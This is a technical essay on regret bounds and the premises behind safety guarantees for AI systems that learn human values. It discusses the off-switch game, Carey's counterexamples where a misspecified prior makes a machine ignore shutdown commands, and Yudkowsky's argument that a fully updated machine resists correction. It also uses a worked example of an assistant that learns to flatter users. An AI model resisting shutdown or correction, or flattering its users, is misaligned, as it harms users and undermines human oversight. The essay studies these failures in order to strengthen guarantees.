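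Research on infra-Bayesianism tries to make the italic premise easier to satisfy by letting a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave others open, so that it can be true without being complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends a very general theory of regret bounds to this setting, with slightly looser bounds. A hypothesis that leaves a lot open supports only a modest guarantee, because the agent has to allow for the worst way of filling in the rest. An incomplete hypothesis is also still false if it misdescribes a feature it covers, for example by claiming that users never mind flattery.

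### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine starts with a prior over possible preferences and learns from what the person does. Its optimal policy has the highest average value when the person's preferences are drawn at random from that prior. This policy therefore minimises Bayesian regret, calculated over the candidate preferences in the prior.

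The best-known argument based on these games concerns the off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine proposes an action whose value to the person, compared with switching off, is $u$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person stops exactly those actions that have a negative $u$, the expected values of the three options are

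$$\mathbb{E}[u], \qquad 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)].$$

Waiting is at least as good as either alternative, since $\max(u,0)$ is never less than $u$ or 0. It is strictly better than acting if the machine thinks that $u$ might be negative. As an argument for safety, this becomes:

1. The machine chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own beliefs.
2. The person can tell whether the action is good, and stops it if it isn't.
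3. *The machine's beliefs give real weight to the person's actual preferences.*
4. Therefore the machine lets the person stop it whenever stopping it would be right.

An assistance game includes the italicised premise by definition, because it models the person's preferences as a draw from the machine's prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasise that the machine must be uncertain about its objective, and conclude that an "appropriate" level of uncertainty leads to safer designs.

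The premise fails for the assistant, which becomes less willing to wait for permission as it becomes more certain of the wrong values. Suppose the proposed action is flattery and switching off means silence. Then $u$ is 3 under $h_1$, 1 under $h_2$ and −1 under $h_3$, while its true value is −2. With equal weights, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth $(3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33$, so the assistant waits. After 100 comparisons, the weight of $h_3$ and the advantage of waiting are both typically around $10^{-27}$, so a one-second delay would be enough to make the assistant act without permission.

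Suppose the user manages to send a stop command, and the assistant believes that users give the wrong command 5% of the time. Each stop command then multiplies the odds of $h_3$ against $h_1$ by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The user would have to send 22 stop commands in a row before the assistant judged silence better than flattery. If the designer had left $h_3$ off the list, no number of commands would be enough, because under every remaining candidate, they would all be mistakes.

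*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) gives formal counterexamples of this kind. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's scenarios, the programmers make a mistake in the machine's set of possible reward functions, and this removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey doesn't dispute the theorem about a machine with a correct prior, but he argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the whole prior being free of programming errors, because it is there partly to deal with such errors. He would prefer shutdown to rest on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the system works.

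Yudkowsky's argument about "fully updated deference" applies even to a machine with no programming errors. A machine that is uncertain about its goals defers to people because it expects to learn from them, so once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. It then maximises the probability-weighted average of the goals it still considers possible, and would resist correction by people who want something else.

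A defender of assistance games can reply that this is harmless if the machine is certain of what the user wants and is right, because it then has no need to ask. The reply is sound, but it relies on the italicized premise and also needs the evidence to single out the true preferences. The assistant's choice records don't do that, even when the prior gives the true preferences some weight. They fit a world in which users want flattery just as well as one in which users merely give in to it. If the two worlds are equally probable, flattery and correction both have an average value of 0.5, compared with 0 for silence. The fully updated assistant is therefore willing to give either reply, though each is the worst possible reply in one of the two worlds.

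*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, shows that if people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. It also examines how the robot's performance suffers when its model of what the person cares about is wrong, and how it might detect this. The paper suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. That is a sensible response to a doubtful prior, but it gives up part of the original argument, in which obedience followed from the machine's uncertainty and designers did not have to add it.

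### Imitating a person

Copying a person's behaviour is a way to avoid inferring their values. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator to act when it is unsure. Its candidates are policies the demonstrator might be following. The argument for its safety is:

1. What the demonstrator would do is acceptably safe.
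2. *The demonstrator's actual policy is one of the candidates and has positive prior weight.*
3. The learner acts on its own only to the extent that all plausible candidates agree.
4. Therefore the learner is unlikely to do anything the demonstrator would have been unlikely to do.

In a simplified version of the rule, a candidate is plausible if its current weight is at least some threshold $\alpha$. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if there are two plausible candidates, and one gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the learner takes the actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. It asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time.

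This works because the true policy is very likely to stay above the threshold. From the proof of the log-loss bound, a candidate's current weight is its prior weight $w$ times $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to the whole record and $q$ is the mixture's probability. If the candidate is the true policy, $q/p$ starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise or fall, because its expected change factor at each observation is

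$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \sum_y q(y) = 1$$

When the demonstrator follows the true policy, the expected value of $q/p$ is 1, or less if that policy rules some actions out. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $q/p$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true policy's weight never falls below $\delta w$. In that case, setting $\alpha$ to $\delta w$ keeps the true policy among the plausible candidates, and the learner never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

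If the demonstrator's policy is missing from the candidates, the argument fails in two places. First, the probabilities in the sum no longer cancel, so even the best candidate can lose nearly all its weight, as it did in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments. Second, agreement between the candidates is no longer evidence about the demonstrator, so if they all give a 5% probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, the learner takes it 5% of the time without asking.

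Cohen and colleagues assume that the human's policy is on the list of candidates. Their theorem allows the list to be countably infinite, so it can include every policy that a computer program could carry out. This makes the assumption much more plausible than it would be for a list of three.

A drawback is that the demonstrator's prior weight is tiny. If the shortest program for the demonstrator has 1,000 bits and its weight is $2^{-1000}$, then $\delta = 0.01$ requires a threshold of about $10^{-303}$. Up to $10^{303}$ candidates could be above that threshold, and the learner can act on its own only where all of those candidates agree. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, but their upper bound on the number of requests grows as the prior weight shrinks. A program for a human would presumably need far more than 1,000 bits.

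Even so, this premise is easier to defend than the corresponding one about values. It concerns behaviour, which developers can observe, so they can compare the candidates' forecasts with what the demonstrator does. The benchmark is also a human being, so people know roughly how good it is. An assistant that imitates an adviser will be frank if the adviser is frank and will flatter clients if the adviser does, and the theorem holds in both cases.

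### An oracle that predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the probability that an AI agent's action will cause harm before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Here the candidates are theories about how the world works.

A cautious guardrail uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts, not the weighted average. Suppose one theory has a weight of 98% and predicts a 0.1% risk from an action, while another has a weight of 2% and predicts a 30% risk. The weighted average is 0.7%, which would pass a limit of 1%, but the guardrail uses 30% and blocks the action. *If the true theory has positive prior weight*, it very probably remains plausible, by the same reasoning as for the demonstrator, and then the true risk can't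 be higher than the guardrail's estimate.

Bengio and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and present their results as a step towards practical guardrails, with open problems remaining. A guardrail also has an easier task than a value learner, because it only has to avoid underestimating harm. If a wrong theory exaggerates the danger, the only damage is that useful actions get blocked. Lowering the threshold for plausibility brings in more theories, which can raise the estimates of harm but not lower them.

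But the theorem takes the definition of harm as given. Suppose the assistant's designer builds a guardrail from its three candidates and counts a reply as harmful if it is worth less than −1 to the user. Flattery is worth −2, so it is certain to be harmful. The candidates assign it values of 3, 2 and 0, so the risk under each is zero, and the guardrail's estimate is also zero at any threshold. This kind of guardrail helps when at least one plausible candidate predicts the harm.

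### Errors a reader could make

Steinhardt, Christiano, Kosoy, Cohen and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues each state the premise their argument depends on. A reader could still make the following mistakes by repeating their conclusions without those premises.

The easiest mistake is to swap the comparator, so that "almost as good as the best candidate" becomes "almost as good as possible", usually because a clause has been dropped. Steinhardt describes a learner that, given enough data, performs as well as any Turing machine. Since a Turing machine can carry out any computation, this can sound like a guarantee of the best possible advice. The guarantee is about prediction, and it compares the learner's success with each program's success on the sequence that actually occurs. A program that gave perfect advice would be no use as a benchmark if it predicted the users' choices badly. The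 meaning of "best candidate" can also change from the best predictor to the best adviser partway through an argument.

A reader can also mistakenly assume that the person's true preferences determine the "loss" in a log-loss bound or the "value" in an assistance game. In the off-switch calculation, for example, $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is the machine's estimate of the action's value to the person, not the actual value. With equal weights on the three candidates, the estimate for flattery was 1, but the true value was −2.

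The third error is treating confidence as accuracy, for example by taking a weight of nearly 100% on $h_1$ as a sign that $h_1$ is right. Yudkowsky mentions a check that can expose this error in his exchange with Steinhardt. If the best hypothesis scores much worse than its own forecasts imply it should, something is wrong with the data or the assumed conditions of the experiment.

The check partly works on the assistant. If $h_1$'s forecasts were right, its log loss would average 0.38 per comparison, but it actually averages 0.60. After 100 comparisons, the total is about 22 higher than expected, while chance would typically account for a difference of about 6. The designer would have good reason to stop trusting $h_1$.

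But the best-fitting model from the list of every possible assignment of values passes the check, even though it recommends flattery. Its actual loss is 0.50 per comparison, which matches the loss expected from its own forecasts.

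## What turns a relative guarantee into an absolute one

An absolute guarantee requires a fact about true value that doesn't come from the list of candidates. This might be the value of one policy, a trusted person's verdict on a sample of replies, or a default that does no harm. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to the research programme that includes *STARC*, calls for quantitative safety guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can audit. It also warns that any method of learning people's values relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology that are unlikely to be exactly right. As in the previous section, italics mark the premise each method adds.

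### A policy of known value

Suppose that *the comparator class contains a policy $\pi_0$, and the designer knows that its true value is at least $v_0$*. The best policy in the class is at least as good as $\pi_0$. If the learner's in-class regret is at most $r$, then

$$V^*(\pi) \;\ge\; V^*(\pi_0) - r \;\ge\; v_0 - r.$$

This holds even if every candidate value model is wrong.

In the assistant example, staying silent is worth 0, and $h_3$ recommends it. If the assistant could see the true value of all three replies after each round, it could run Hedge on its three candidates, with losses rescaled to between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds its regret would be at most $5\sqrt{10{,}000 \ln 3/2} \approx 371$, or 0.037 per round, so the average true value of its replies would be at least −0.037. Its candidates recommend only flattery and silence, so it would flatter less than 2% of the time.

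The assistant's real record contains only choices. The inequality is still true, but nothing in the record keeps $r$ small. Flattery has an in-class regret of 2, so the inequality shows only that the assistant's value is at least −2, which is the worst possible. The designer could instead give a reply a reward of 1 when users pick it over a random alternative. Flattery would then earn 0.75 on average, correction 0.60 and silence 0.15. Having silence in the class would guarantee a win rate of nearly 15%, which an assistant that always flatters easily achieves.

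Even with the right feedback, a safe comparator gives a weak guarantee, because an assistant that does no worse than silence may never point out the mistake. The designer also has to be right about $v_0$. If users take silence as approval and hand in the faulty work, silence might be worth −1.5, and the guarantee falls by however much the designer overestimated $v_0$.

### Testing the fit against the noise floor

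A designer who has only users' choices can at least find out how well the best candidate predicts them. To do this, the designer shows the same pair of replies many times. The fraction of users who pick each reply estimates the true percentage, and the log loss of a forecast equal to those percentages is the noise floor. This assumes that the repeated comparisons are independent and come from the same kinds of users and situations as the rest of the data.

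For the assistant, 100 comparisons of flattery with correction would be plenty to show that $h_1$ is wrong. If $h_1$ were right, users would pick flattery about 88 times, give or take 3, but they pick it about 60 times. Over all three pairs, $h_1$'s loss per comparison is 0.097 above the floor, which is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve from seeing only the pair. Knowing this gap makes the guarantee absolute for forecasts. After $T$ comparisons, the mixture's expected loss per comparison is at most $0.097 + \ln 3 / T$ above the floor.

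The check that Yudkowsky mentions compares a model's loss with the loss its own forecasts imply. It needs no repeats but detects less. If a model gives every choice a probability of 50%, its forecasts imply a loss of 0.693, and its actual loss is exactly that. It passes the check even though its loss is 0.194 above the floor.

With only five comparisons per pair, the observed fractions fit their own small sample too well, and the estimated floor is about 0.11 too low on average. Even a perfect model would appear to have a larger gap than $h_1$ really has. With 100 comparisons per pair, the error falls to about 0.005, but repeats are expensive, and developers rarely ask people to compare the same two long replies 100 times.

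A model with a gap of zero predicts choices as well as possible, but its values could still be wrong, because the floor depends only on what people choose. A model at the floor correctly predicts that 60% of users pick flattery over correction, whether they want flattery or merely give in to it. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks flattery above correction, even though its gap is only about 0.001.

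A large gap doesn't show that the values are wrong, either. The candidate with the true values, $h^*$, has a much larger gap than $h_1$, so a designer who deleted candidates with large gaps would delete $h^*$ before $h_1$. The test evaluates the values and choice model together, so it can show that the combination is wrong but not which part to fix.

### Auditing a sample of outcomes

The designer can also measure true value directly on a small scale. For example, an experienced editor could read the user's work closely, and talk to the user a month later, before judging how good the assistant's reply was. This is too slow to do for every reply, so the editor judges only a random sample. This method assumes that *the trusted judgement equals the true value on average*.

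Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of replies to check. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the judged values of $n$ replies drawn independently, $\bar X$ their average and $\mu$ the true average, and let the values span a range of width $B$. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality and the lemma behind the Hedge bound give

$$P(\bar X - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{s\sum_i (X_i - \mu)}\Big] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon + n s^2 B^2/8}.$$

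The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon/B^2$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most twice this. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The assistant's replies have values from −2 to 3, so $B = 5$. For 95% confidence, the required sample sizes are:

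| Largest error in the average value | Replies to audit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 185 |
| 0.25 | 738 |
| 0.1 | 4,612 |

The sample size doesn't depend on how many replies the assistant gives, so 185 audits are enough for a thousand replies or a billion. They would show that the flattering assistant's average value is at most about −1.5, which is clearly worse than silence. The calculation uses no candidate value models and no choice model.

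A designer can also use an audit to choose a policy. If the editor judges all three possible replies in each sampled situation, the designer can use the same sample to score every policy they might consider. To cover $M$ policies at once, replace $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the formula with $\ln(2M/\delta)$. For a million policies and an error of 0.5, the audit requires 876 situations. With 95% confidence, the policy that scores best in the audit is then within 1 of the best of the million.

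The audit's weak point is its judge, the editor. If the editor also likes praise and overrates flattery by 2.5, the audit will put flattery's value at about 0.5, and further audits will only make the designer more confident that flattery is better than silence. The audit also depends on the sample being random, the assistant behaving the same way when nobody is checking, and future users resembling past ones.

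Rare disasters require much larger samples. If one reply in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 185 audits has an 83% chance of including none, and it takes about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If such a reply is worth −100, $B$ rises to 103, and estimating the average to within 0.5 takes about 78,000 audits.

### Adapting to unknown misfit

If feedback on true value arrives in every round, the learner can respond to misfit. It could widen its class, subject to the trade-off between approximation and estimation error described earlier. In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) instead run several learning algorithms side by side, each with a claimed regret bound that may be false.

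In each round, their method uses the algorithm whose claimed regret so far is lowest, which keeps the claims roughly equal. It also tests the claims against each other. Let $U_i$ be the total reward that algorithm $i$ has earned in $n_i$ rounds, $R_i$ its claimed regret over those rounds, and $m_i$ a margin for chance. The method removes algorithm $i$ if, for some other algorithm $j$,

$$\frac{U_i}{n_i} + \frac{R_i}{n_i} + m_i \;<\; \frac{U_j}{n_j} - m_j.$$

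If algorithm $i$'s claim is true, the best possible average reward is at most the left-hand side. It must also be at least the right-hand side, given what algorithm $j$ has already earned. For example, suppose one algorithm averages 0.3 per round and claims a regret of 0.1 per round, while another averages 0.6, and both margins are 0.05. If the first algorithm's claim were true, the best possible average would be at most 0.45, but the second algorithm's rewards show that at least 0.55 is possible, so the claim is false.

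When the misfit $\varepsilon$ is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm, each set to half the assumed misfit of the previous one. With ten features and a million attempts at a task, eight copies are enough. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is then roughly the number of copies times the best valid bound. This assumes that the observed rewards reveal true value and that at least one of the claimed bounds holds.

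A bound of this kind can be absolute, but it then includes the misfit term described earlier, which grows with the number of rounds. Foster and colleagues contrast their guarantee, which is against the true optimum, with agnostic results, which compare the learner only with the best policy in its class. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) proves that most algorithms that use a fitted reward model can't avoid such a term in the worst case. With $K$ actions, the term adds regret in every round of at least order $\sqrt{K}$ times the average misfit.

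The test in regret balancing is relative because it compares the algorithms only with each other. If they all earn 0.3 per round when 0.9 is possible, no record contradicts any claim, and the test keeps them all. If the rewards are users' choices, an algorithm that corrects mistakes earns 0.60 per round while one that flatters earns 0.75. Once the margins are small enough, the test removes the algorithm that corrects mistakes if it claims a regret of less than 0.15 per round.

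### Robots that notice when no hypothesis fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a robot arm that estimates how well its hypotheses explain what a person does. Each hypothesis $\theta$ is a set of weights on features, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and assigns a cost to every movement. The choice model is Boltzmann-rational, meaning a movement's probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means noisier behaviour.

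Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$ and treat it as the robot's confidence that it understands the person. If the most likely $\beta$ is below a threshold for every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. This assumes that a person's behavior looks fairly consistent under the right hypothesis and erratic under all the others.

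Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the hypotheses cover it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right hypothesis for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
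| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop hypothesis for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | The right hypothesis from all 12 demonstrations together, but no clear answer from a single one |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot had a wrong hypothesis that fitted well. The fourth case shows the opposite error. People lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's cost function favoured moving it to the table at once, so natural movements looked like noise to the robot.

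In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. The robot estimated $\beta$ by comparing each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knew about in the same way. When people corrected something outside its hypotheses, this robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push. When the hypotheses covered the correction, the two did not differ significantly. (Regret here meant the difference in features between the robot's path and a target path set by the researchers.)

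Participants also reported less unintended learning, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly between the two methods. The robot avoided learning something incorrect but still had no way to learn what participants were trying to teach it.

The assistant resembles the third case. If it estimated $\beta$ for each candidate, where $\beta = 1$ gives the usual Bradley-Terry rule, the best fit would be about 0.57 for $h_1$ and 0 for the true values, so it would have some confidence in flattery and none in what users want. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a misfit for slight noise in the person's behavior, especially if it has a rich set of hypotheses. The robot would then need much more human input before every hypothesis failed.

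### Asking when the candidates disagree

Steinhardt's sketch of an AI that can query its programmer needed some way to recognise when to ask. A simple rule is to ask whenever the candidates disagree about which reply to give. Suppose a trusted adviser can always say which of two replies is truly better. The learner asks the adviser about the disputed replies and removes every candidate that ranked them wrongly. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so a list of $N$ candidates leads to at most $N$ questions. If *the remaining candidates are right whenever they all recommend the same reply*, the learner always gives the best available reply.

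At first, flattery ranks highest under $h_1$ and $h_2$ and silence ranks highest under $h_3$, so the assistant asks which is better. After the adviser says silence, the assistant removes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and stays silent from then on. This one question raises the true value of its reply from −2 to 0, which removes all the estimation error but leaves the approximation error of 3.

The assistant never asks whether flattery is better than correction, because all three candidates rank flattery higher. More data can't change this, because the trigger depends on how the candidates rank the replies, not on how well they predict choices. If the designer had left out $h_3$, the other two would both have recommended flattery, and the assistant would have flattered forever without asking anything. The ensemble experiments described earlier suggest that such shared mistakes are common.

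Asking about every disputed pair before removing any candidates works better here. The candidates also disagree about correction and silence, and the adviser says that correction is better. No candidate agrees with both answers, so the designer learns that the whole list is wrong. The two answers also imply that correction is better than flattery, although the assistant never asked about that pair. But if the assistant had asked only about correction and silence, the true answer would have led it to remove $h_2$ and $h_3$, keep $h_1$, its worst candidate, and flatter.

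The main drawback is the time required from the adviser. A learner can save some of that time by ignoring candidates with very low weight, but after 100 comparisons this would lead the assistant to ignore $h_3$, the only candidate under which a different action is best.

### No worse than a baseline

Kosoy also requires that an AI should not fail catastrophically even when it can't model its user. This requirement is a comparison with a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The designer only needs to know that the baseline is fairly safe, not its exact value.

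Let $S$ be some event that the AI could observe. Kosoy compares two policies. One follows the baseline until $S$ happens, and the other follows the learning algorithm until $S$ happens. After that, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's own beliefs and preferences. The algorithm's dangerousness with respect to $S$ is the difference in expected utility:

$$D_S = \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \text{baseline until } S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \text{learner until } S\big].$$

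If $D_S$ is zero or negative, running the AI until $S$ does no harm compared with the baseline.

Kosoy includes $S$ to rule out policies that do no damage now but destroy opportunities that a better AI could use later. In an invented example, an assistant gives advice worth 1 a day for 100 days, while the baseline is worth 0 a day. On its first day, the assistant permanently deletes the user's old drafts. From day 11, the best policy could earn 3 a day with the drafts but only 1 a day without them. Over the 100 days, the assistant beats the baseline by 100 to 0. But if $S$ is the start of day 11 and the best policy takes over then, the total is 270 after following the baseline and 100 after following the assistant, so $D_S$ is 170.

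This definition assumes that the user's preferences stay consistent over time. For users whose preferences change, Kosoy proposes adding up the loss at each step, judged by the user's beliefs and preferences at that moment.

Her argument that low dangerousness is attainable resembles the argument for an audit. She treats a user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. If the AI draws questions from a fixed distribution and checks its predictions against the user's answers, it gains valid information about those beliefs without needing a correct prior over them. It can then take only the actions that this information shows to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. But an AI that never learns to predict the answers may have nothing useful to do.

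Kosoy adds that, for safety alone, developers wouldn't need to understand how the AI finds its actions. The AI could attach a formal safety certificate to each action, and developers would have to trust only the program that checks the certificates. An AI with low dangerousness should also accept being switched off if the user's stated beliefs support it. It might resist briefly in ways that do no lasting damage, but doing something irreversible to the user would lose too much future value.

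She also questions whether people have a stable mapping from questions to answers, since the order of the questions can change what they say. She thinks this is manageable, because if someone's beliefs support several interpretations equally well, any of them should be good enough.

Her other, more serious doubt concerns a design she had been considering, in which the user hears arguments for and against an answer. The AI can become certain of how the user would answer a question, but no amount of evidence can guarantee that the user wouldn't change their mind after hearing a rebuttal. If the design needs debate, she thinks the bound on dangerousness looks infeasible.

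Mistakes in what users say also become mistakes in the criterion. If users tell the assistant that they want flattery, and would admit that they don't only after a long conversation, the criterion counts flattery as safe.

### Models that leave part of the world open

The infra-Bayesian approach described earlier uses less specific candidates, so one of them is more likely to be true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a model gives each action a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment may pick any distribution in the set, even a different one each time. An action's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward in its set, and regret is how far the learner falls short of the highest worst-case value of any action. For example, if a true model says only that correction earns between 0.6 and 0.9 and silence earns 0.5, the benchmark is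 0.6, even if correction always earns 0.9 in practice. For tasks with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret over $T$ attempts is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithms, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient. So if *one of the models is true*, the learner's average reward eventually comes close to that model's highest worst-case value or exceeds it. This guarantee is still relative, because it is measured against a worst-case value. The framework also assumes that the learner can calculate its reward from what it observes, and the assistant can't do that for the true value of its replies.
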